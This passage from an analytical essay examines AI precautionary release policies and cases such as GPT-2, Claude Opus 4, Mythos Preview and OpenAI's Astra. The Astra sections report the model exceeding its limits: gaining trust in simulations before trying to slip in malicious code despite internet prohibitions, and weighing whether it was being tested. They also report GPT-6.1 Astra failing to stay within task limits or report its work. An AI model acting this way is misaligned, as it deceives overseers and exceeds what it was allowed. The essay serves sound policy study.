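Each tracked category has two thresholds. A High capability would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic training make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that has one. A Critical capability would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while it is developing the model.

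OpenAI's framework is less clear about uncertainty. It defines thresholds by what a model can do, not by what the company has failed to rule out. It does allow for caution in one case: if a model may be deliberately performing badly on tests, the company can assume a high estimate of the model's true capabilities.

OpenAI went further than this with Astra in August 2026, tightening security before it had classified the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company compared this with its approach to biology in 2025. So in practice, OpenAI treats "not ruled out" as a reason to act, at least when acting doesn't mean stopping altogether.

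OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards would be good enough. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't yet specified them. When Astra approached the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Writing the rules that late is risky because the company already knows which rules would let it release a valuable product.

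OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with a High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Without that last condition, two companies could keep matching each other's weaker safeguards until neither had any.

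### Google DeepMind's early warnings and Meta's benefit test

Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. It builds a safety margin into its tests by setting a lower "alert threshold," so that testers get a warning before a model reaches the critical level.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level gives Google DeepMind time to prepare. Without it, a model might pass the critical level soon after one test and remain unprotected until the next. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company responds with a plan that may involve more testing, stronger safeguards or pausing release, since reaching the threshold doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company must make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk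 is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public.

This is a modest use of potentiality reasoning. The company prepares for what a model might become able to do, but waits until it knows more to decide how much to restrict the model. The approach works well if models improve steadily between tests, but a sudden jump in capability could take a model past both levels at once.

Google DeepMind mentions benefits only in general terms. The first version of its framework, in 2024, said that stronger safeguards might slow innovation and reduce access, and that the company had to find the right balance, but it didn't explain how. The company also says that some safeguards would benefit society much less if only one developer adopted them, and it treats these as recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic takes a similar position in the third version of its policy.

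Meta's 2025 framework started from catastrophic outcomes rather than capabilities. The company described specific threat scenarios and assessed how much a model would help someone carry one out. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta couldn't prevent this, the company would stop developing it. If the model would help significantly, but not enough for someone to carry out the whole attack, Meta would not release it publicly until it had reduced the risk.

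The word "uniquely" made other companies' releases relevant, because a person who could succeed just as well with another model wouldn't need Meta's. It also made stopping development hard to justify, because testers can often show that a model helps with part of an attack but will struggle to show that no other combination of tools would work.

Meta said that it considered benefits as well as risks, and argued that this would push its staff toward safeguards that reduced the danger without destroying the model's value. This responds directly to the symmetry objection, and is a sensible position for a company known for releasing open weights. But Meta gave no method for comparing a scientific benefit with a risk of mass death, so two conscientious reviewers could apply the framework to the same model and disagree.

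### Safety margins in the European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health and safety. Developers can show that they are complying by following the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

A company that signs must say in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It defines measurable levels of risk, based mainly on capabilities, and must include at least one that its model has not reached. It applies these criteria with a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company can't go ahead with the model until it has dealt with the problem.

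The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that testers failed to bring out its full ability, or that people get around the safeguards. The Code therefore requires companies to account for capabilities that the model has not yet shown. Each company chooses the size of its margin and must justify that choice.

The Code also mentions the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that scientists don't yet know enough about to assess fully. Under the Code, the company decides whether a risk is acceptable without a separate step for weighing benefits. Someone applying Sunstein's criticism would ask why a company should have to allow for underestimating a model's dangers but not for underestimating its medical uses.

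A supporter of the Code could reply that the company already has a strong incentive to consider benefits, because it wants to sell the model, but that the law has to make it consider harms to people who aren't its customers. This reply is persuasive when customers pay for most of the benefits. It is weaker for open-weight models, since the developer earns little from the people who benefit most from downloading them.

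### State laws that require disclosure

California and New York have mostly not set a release criterion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They must follow this framework, publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

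SB 53 doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. A developer could promise to restrict models whenever it can't rule out danger, or only when it has strong evidence of danger, and would then have to keep that promise. This helps outsiders spot broken promises, but it may also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so breaking a commitment in its voluntary policy would not necessarily break the law.

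SB 53 includes a rule on marginal risk. A developer doesn't have to count the danger from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a large AI model, such as a textbook. If the only other source is a competitor's chatbot, the developer still has to count it.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill if legislators brought it closer to California's law, and they dropped the ban. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

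The bill's "unreasonable" standard would have tested the symmetry objection, because a judge might have had to weigh a model's benefits even though the bill was about harms. Courts often decide whether a risk was reasonable by comparing it with the burden of avoiding it, including the value of what people would have to give up. Disclosure laws don't require anyone to make that comparison.

### Federal policy on open weights

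In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, assessed the marginal risks and benefits of open weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them.

The NTIA instead recommended that the government collect evidence about the most capable models, compare it with indicators of danger chosen beforehand, and restrict access to future models if necessary.

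The agency's approach answers the symmetry objection better than most company policies do, because the agency applied the same standard to risks and benefits. It declined to restrict models for a danger that nobody had established, but it also didn't treat unproven benefits as a reason to rule out future restrictions. However, since nobody can recall open weights, the plan depends on warning signs appearing first in weaker or closed models.

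Federal policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted openly published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the controls that May, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models. Neither these changes nor the voluntary testing and export controls of June 2026 gave developers a settled rule for how much evidence of danger justifies a restriction.

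### Proposals to let the government block models

Members of Congress had made three major proposals to fill this gap by early December 2026, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The proposed laws differ in what happens while officials are still unsure about a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Until officials reached a conclusion, the company could not release the model, and the people who would have used it would go without. If the government can only block releases, a company can release its model unless officials object, so uncertainty favors release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would include a blocking power but no binding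 federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, which could reduce the uncertainty.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive also calls for legislation from Congress that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies, and would limit the speed of AI development (Amodei, 2026). Amodei thinks slowing development would make it safer, but that stopping it would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because the benefits are so large. A law like this would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitment to pause, because its American rivals would have to slow down too.

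A federal regulator would face the same choice as the companies. If officials could block a model because they couldn't rule out a danger, they could probably block every leading model, since tests of such capable models rarely rule out much. If they had to prove the danger first, they might be too late to stop an open release. A law could vary the standard by type of release, for example by requiring a strong safety case before a company publishes weights but accepting weaker evidence for hosted access.

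### Reasons for leaving benefits out

A policy can leave benefits out of individual decisions and still partly answer the symmetry objection if its thresholds take benefits into account. In version 2.2 of its policy, for example, Anthropic justified its first threshold for biological and similar weapons partly by saying that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities." It set no threshold for hacking and said one might prove unnecessary because defenders could use the same skills.

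OpenAI's fifth test, which takes reversibility into account, has a similar effect. But this answers the objection only for a whole category, not for each model. OpenAI set thresholds for hacking while Anthropic was only watching it, although both companies recognized that hacking skills have defensive value. The balance of harm and benefit in a category can also change, as it would if biologists found a way to make vaccines within days.

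People who defend fixed safety rules worry most about motivated reasoning. A company that stands to earn billions from a model will find it easy to believe that the model is good for humanity. If the company's policy lets benefits outweigh risks, staff can always describe a bigger benefit. Karnofsky accepts that rigid commitments guard against this, but argues that they also bind companies to mistakes, because nobody can predict which safeguards will matter in a few years. Karnofsky would rather get as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain."

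Harm to a business is different from a loss to the public. A filter that annoys a large customer may cost a company more than one that blocks a hundred researchers who study rare diseases. Someone who weighs safety only against business goals will notice the annoyed customer but may miss the blocked researchers.

Another defense of these policies is that most call for safeguards rather than withholding models. If protections against weapon-making barely affect ordinary users, a company can adopt them without first calculating the benefits of every model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy went some way toward limiting the effect on users by requiring the company, when several temporary safeguards were safe enough, to choose the one that changed least for its customers.

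This is a good argument for narrow safeguards, but not for a rule such as OpenAI's, under which a Critical capability could halt development. Halting development may sacrifice very large benefits, and a company that ignores them is assuming that no benefit could justify the risk. That may be true of a model that could cause millions of deaths, but the company should still state this assumption and explain why the model couldn't prevent a comparable number of deaths.

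The policies that do weigh benefits don't explain how to weigh them against risks. A useful risk-benefit determination would specify who would benefit and who would be at risk, and would compare full release with narrower options such as trusted access. Otherwise a company could justify almost any danger by saying that its model "advances science."

In its determination, Anthropic must explain why the benefits of the models it has deployed justify their risks, but version 3.4 of its policy doesn't require it to explain why a model's risks outweigh the benefits lost by withholding it. When the company paused general releases in November 2026, its policy did not require it to estimate what doctors, programmers or anyone else would lose.

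## What happened after models were restricted as a precaution

Companies have restricted several well-known models because of what people might do with them. Some of these decisions are now old enough to check against later evidence.

### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

OpenAI's GPT-2 could continue almost any passage, often for several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it usually took a few tries to get a good result. On familiar topics such as Brexit, its attempts were reasonable about half the time. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water.

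After seeing how well the model wrote, OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam, though it had not seen anyone do harm with it. In February 2019 the company published a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure this was the right decision, and that some other researchers could build an equivalent model.

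Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academics who study language processing as largely negative. Some said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Delip Rao, an expert on text generation, told The Verge that poor writing rarely holds back fake news, since people make much of it by copying pieces of other stories.

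Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also worked for the chip company Nvidia, said the decision put academics at a big disadvantage, while a government that wanted propaganda could easily afford to build its own version. Commey later made the same point with a mathematical argument that withholding a model mainly delays people who can't get a substitute.

Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, replied that the company wanted to be cautious because it could not reverse a full release. He added that OpenAI had been warning about both GPT-2 and a broader class of text generators, and should have distinguished the two more clearly. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that people had come to depend on social media for facts just as fakes were becoming easier to make.

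In May, OpenAI decided to release the model in stages. It published a larger version that month, another in August and the full model in November. It also partnered with four research groups to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe what they learned.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model was barely more convincing than the August version, which people could already download, and this made OpenAI more willing to release it. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists, which showed that one of the feared uses was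 technically possible.

OpenAI found little sign that anyone was trying to misuse GPT-2. Its staff watched online forums and found people discussing misuse, but they showed limited technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's warning had drawn some of the attention the company was worried about.

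When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." This is limited evidence about the full model, because OpenAI had been watching what people did with the smaller versions. OpenAI also could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. However, others had published similar or larger models by then, and OpenAI hadn't seen significant misuse of those either.

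Nobody measured how much harm the delay did. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, argued that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people from copying it. He reasoned that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting the text they generated.

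OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2 itself. But the precaution caused fairly little inconvenience, since people could use smaller versions throughout and had to wait only nine months for the full one. The main benefit may have been practice in releasing models in stages. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models, because it wanted to give future developers a complete example. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the staged release did little good in this case but might set a useful precedent.

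### Claude Opus 4 and the fear of biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company had run trials in which novices tried to work out how to make a biological weapon. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, the novices did significantly better with an unrestricted Opus 4 than with Google or earlier models.

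Anthropic had therefore seen the model help people on paper, but not in a laboratory. Kaplan said the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out." Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calls the possibility of AI helping individuals make and use such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established."

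Anthropic still released the model to the public. It added filters that checked users' messages and the model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and exempted some users from the filters after checking them individually. It also offered rewards of up to $26,000 to anyone who found a general way around the filters. To prevent theft of the weights, it used more than 100 security measures, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are a large file, these limits would slow a thief down and make them more likely to get caught.

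The filters needed some extra computing power, and Anthropic expected them to block harmless questions occasionally. They seemed to make misuse much harder. When Anthropic invited the public to attack an earlier version, 339 people got the model to answer the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got it to answer all eight, which took them about 50 hours on average. The filters Anthropic deployed may have been weaker, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests.

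### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

Later that summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether Opus 4 and similar models could help novices with real laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three of the tasks formed the core of a method for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a harmless virus.

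The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without their safety filters. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available near the end of the study.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Anyone who thought test scores predicted practical help would have expected AI to make a difference, because o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

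The models did seem to help with some of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8% grew human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

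The trial couldn't settle the question because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

People disagree about why the models didn't help more. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as handling cells without contaminating them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation.

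Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. That would make little difference if poor hand skills were the main obstacle, but if the main obstacle was bad advice, the trial is much less reassuring about newer models.

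AI has had a clearer effect on biology tasks that people do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But people using a model often do worse than the model could do alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores for one set of difficult questions about virology experiments. Novices with models scored 28% and leading experts scored 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves.

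Studies of attack planning have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in which the research organization RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks. Models from the summer of 2023 made no significant difference to the quality of their plans. Gupta and colleagues then ran a larger trial at Amazon before a model's release. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. They confirmed a substantial improvement only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, and not for biological ones.

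The company Reflection used a different comparison for its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether an early version of Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The results were not statistically significant. Even a large trial of this kind could show only whether Beam was more dangerous than Kimi K3, not whether either model was safe.

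The evidence so far suggests that Opus 4 would not have turned many novices into competent virologists. That doesn't show the filters were a mistake, because they left most uses of the model unaffected, and a precaution with few drawbacks can be worthwhile even if an epidemic is unlikely. Withholding Opus 4 altogether would have been much harder to justify.

Anthropic had said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it found that Opus 4 didn't need them. It has since extended them because later models were more capable. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the company's next decision depended little on whether Opus 4 had needed the filters.

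### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of a dangerous ability when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. In a test using real flaws in the Firefox browser, 72.4% of its attempts produced an attack that could run the attacker's own code, compared with 0.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

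The harm was still only potential. Nobody outside Anthropic had used the model to attack anyone, and defenders could use the same ability to repair software. Anthropic offered the model only to organizations that maintain important software, under a program called Project Glasswing, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's scaling policy didn't require the restriction. The company had judged the catastrophic risks covered by the policy to be low, and it said explicitly that the policy was not the reason for its decision. This reflects well on the company's judgment but not on its policy, since the restriction was the most important one Anthropic had ever placed on a model.

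Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because its hacking ability was dangerous, so the public also lost access to the company's best model for programming and for helping with research. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5, to the public with filters. The case for withholding Mythos Preview completely therefore depends on whether Anthropic could have built adequate filters sooner. If it couldn't, nine weeks was a fairly short delay.

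The model's success in AISI's simulated network attacks confirmed that the danger was real, but the simulations can't show whether Project Glasswing made the public safer. The best measure would be how many serious flaws the partners fixed before attackers found them. A count of repaired flaws would overstate the program's benefit, because the partners would have found some of them with older tools. It would also miss flaws that volunteers could have fixed if Anthropic had given them access.

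A skeptic could argue that Anthropic restricted the model for reasons other than safety. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive, as critics of OpenAI pointed out in 2019. Anthropic might also have lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone.

The terms of access are some evidence against the second explanation, that the company was merely short of computers. In that case it could have raised its price and let customers use the model for anything, instead of limiting them to cybersecurity. The terms don't rule out a commercial motive, since early access to a powerful model is a good way to win large customers. But a precaution can be sensible even if the company takes it for selfish reasons. Its motives matter more for predicting whether it will do the same when caution is bad for business.

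### Astra and the suspicion that proved correct

When OpenAI said on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical hacking ability, it moved tests of the model into isolated environments, restricted its network access and monitored everything it did for risky actions. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion within a month. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading company to publicly slow work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

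On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. It had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

The precaution of August 7, taken for fear that Astra might be at the Critical level, caused only part of OpenAI's delay. It is hard to say how much, because the company had other reasons to slow down. It paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it made their environments more secure, and restarted the biggest on August 28.

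OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, starting with businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The company initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It had trained the model to resist attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, and in testing the model refused 91.5% of such attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

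OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company was using significant computing power to watch for unauthorized actions by the model.

Some evidence suggested that this monitoring was necessary. Transformer describes simulations by AISI in which Astra made useful contributions to a software project to gain trust, then tried to get malicious code accepted. It sometimes did this even though its instructions prohibited internet access. AISI cautioned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it might have behaved differently in a real one. In OpenAI's own test, Astra had never attacked the baited targets.

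AISI reported further results on December 1. Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network was well protected, and the testers had not planted any flaws for the models to find. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. AISI still thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

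OpenAI's suspicion in August was therefore correct. If it had waited for proof before tightening security, it would have spent more than three weeks working with a Critical model under rules meant for a weaker one. This is a good argument for taking precautions inside a company while testing continues, but a weaker one for keeping a model from the public, since OpenAI had not planned to release Astra that week and released it two days after confirming the danger.

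### A model held back for what it had done

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of behavior its testers had already observed. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and telling users what work it had done.

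OpenAI didn't need potentiality reasoning to establish the problem. A critic could argue that the behavior was harmless, but not that the model might just as easily turn out to be unusually obedient, because testers had seen that it wasn't. OpenAI still had to predict how much damage the model would do if it behaved the same way for customers.

Jain explained that a model that strictly respects limits may also give up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models, and customers lost that improvement when OpenAI held the model back. But they could still use the first version of Astra, and OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. When a company holds back one version of a model, the public loses only the difference between that version and the best one available.

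### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Anthropic has paused general releases until its protections against misuse improve. The pause covers far more than one version of one model. The company has also delayed training its next model, and Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay.

The company has demonstrated some of the dangers that concern it, including its models' hacking ability. For models it hasn't finished training, the pause rests on a forecast that they will be too capable for the current filters to handle.

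It is too early to know whether the forecast is right. The public is probably losing little for now, because it can still use Anthropic's existing models and its competitors' new ones. The loss will grow if the pause lasts long enough for Anthropic's unreleased models to become much more useful than anything the public has.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Suppose a company restricts a model and no one observes any harm. The model may have been harmless, or the restriction may have worked. Attackers may have had no interest in the model, or may have used it without anyone noticing.

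When a company restricts a model, the absence of harm is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that someone will use it in a visible attack within a year of an unrestricted release, but only a 10% chance if the company restricts it. If it isn't dangerous, nobody will use it in such an attack.

A year without incident lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 5% if it was released without restriction, but only to about 9% if it was restricted. A year without incident under the restriction is what people who thought it was necessary and people who thought it was foolish both expected.

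A decision to restrict a model can be right even if the model turns out to be harmless. If a company restricts 20 models that each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, on average 19 will be harmless. Restricting all 20 may still be right if a dangerous one could start an epidemic and the restrictions do little harm, but it would be wrong if the worst likely outcome was more spam.

Companies could make their record much easier to judge by publishing, whenever they restrict a model, a rough probability that it is dangerous. If a company says "20%" about ten models and later testing finds that two were dangerous, its estimates were reasonable. If none of 50 such models turns out to be dangerous, its estimates were far too high. If a company says only that it "can't rule out" a danger, later testing can't show that it was wrong, so nobody can learn from its mistakes.

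Lost benefits are even harder to see than prevented harms. Solaiman and colleagues could list what people had done with the smaller versions of GPT-2, such as completing code and correcting grammar, but not what people would have done with the full model during the nine months it was withheld. If a filter blocks a researcher's question, the researcher usually doesn't know whether the answer would have led to a discovery.

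The effect of a successful filter can also be hard to measure. CBS News reports that Anthropic blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could have helped the development of biological weapons. Some of these people may have been dangerous. Others may have been doing ordinary research that resembled weapons work, like the antivenom requests that filters blocked in tests. Anthropic would have to investigate the people it blocked to find out how much harm it had prevented.

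### Comparisons that would settle more

Researchers can tell a mistaken fear from a successful restriction by testing each separately. One test is a controlled comparison of people who have the unrestricted model with people who don't. Hong and colleagues did this by giving novices models without filters. Few of the novices succeeded, and a restriction couldn't have been the reason because none was in place.

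A second test compares the restricted model with the unrestricted one. Anthropic did part of this when it paid people to attack its filters. Together, the two tests help to explain why a feared harm never happened:

| Does the unrestricted model give real help with the harm? | Does the restriction remove that help? | Likely explanation if no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The restriction may have prevented harm, if anyone wanted to cause it |
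| Yes | No | Attackers weren't interested, failed for other reasons, or went unnoticed |
| No | Yes | The fear was probably mistaken, and the restriction cost something for no benefit |
| No | No | The fear was probably mistaken, and the restriction made no difference |

The tests can't show how many people want to cause harm. To estimate that, researchers could track attacks after a similar model becomes available without restrictions, which happens fairly often because open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones within months. If attacks increase soon after such a release, the earlier restriction on the closed model was probably preventing some attacks, and if they don't, the fear was probably exaggerated.

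This comparison is imperfect because defenders may have used the delay to fix their software, so attacks might stay rare because the restriction worked. To check this, researchers would need to compare targets that had installed the fixes with similar ones that hadn't. If only the unprotected targets suffered more attacks, the delay was useful.

A developer could use a lottery to measure the benefits lost by restricting a model. Suppose 400 hospitals and laboratories qualify for trusted access to a new model, but the developer will admit only 200 at first. It could choose the 200 at random, admit the rest six months later, and compare how many patients the two groups diagnosed correctly or how many software flaws they repaired in the meantime. The difference would be a fair estimate of what the second group lost by waiting.

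The lottery would measure only the benefits the developer had thought to track, and only among organizations that qualified. It would still provide much better evidence than companies have published about any of the restrictions described here. Anthropic could run one during its current pause if it gives its unreleased models to selected partners, but it would need to choose the partners by lot and decide what to measure before they start.
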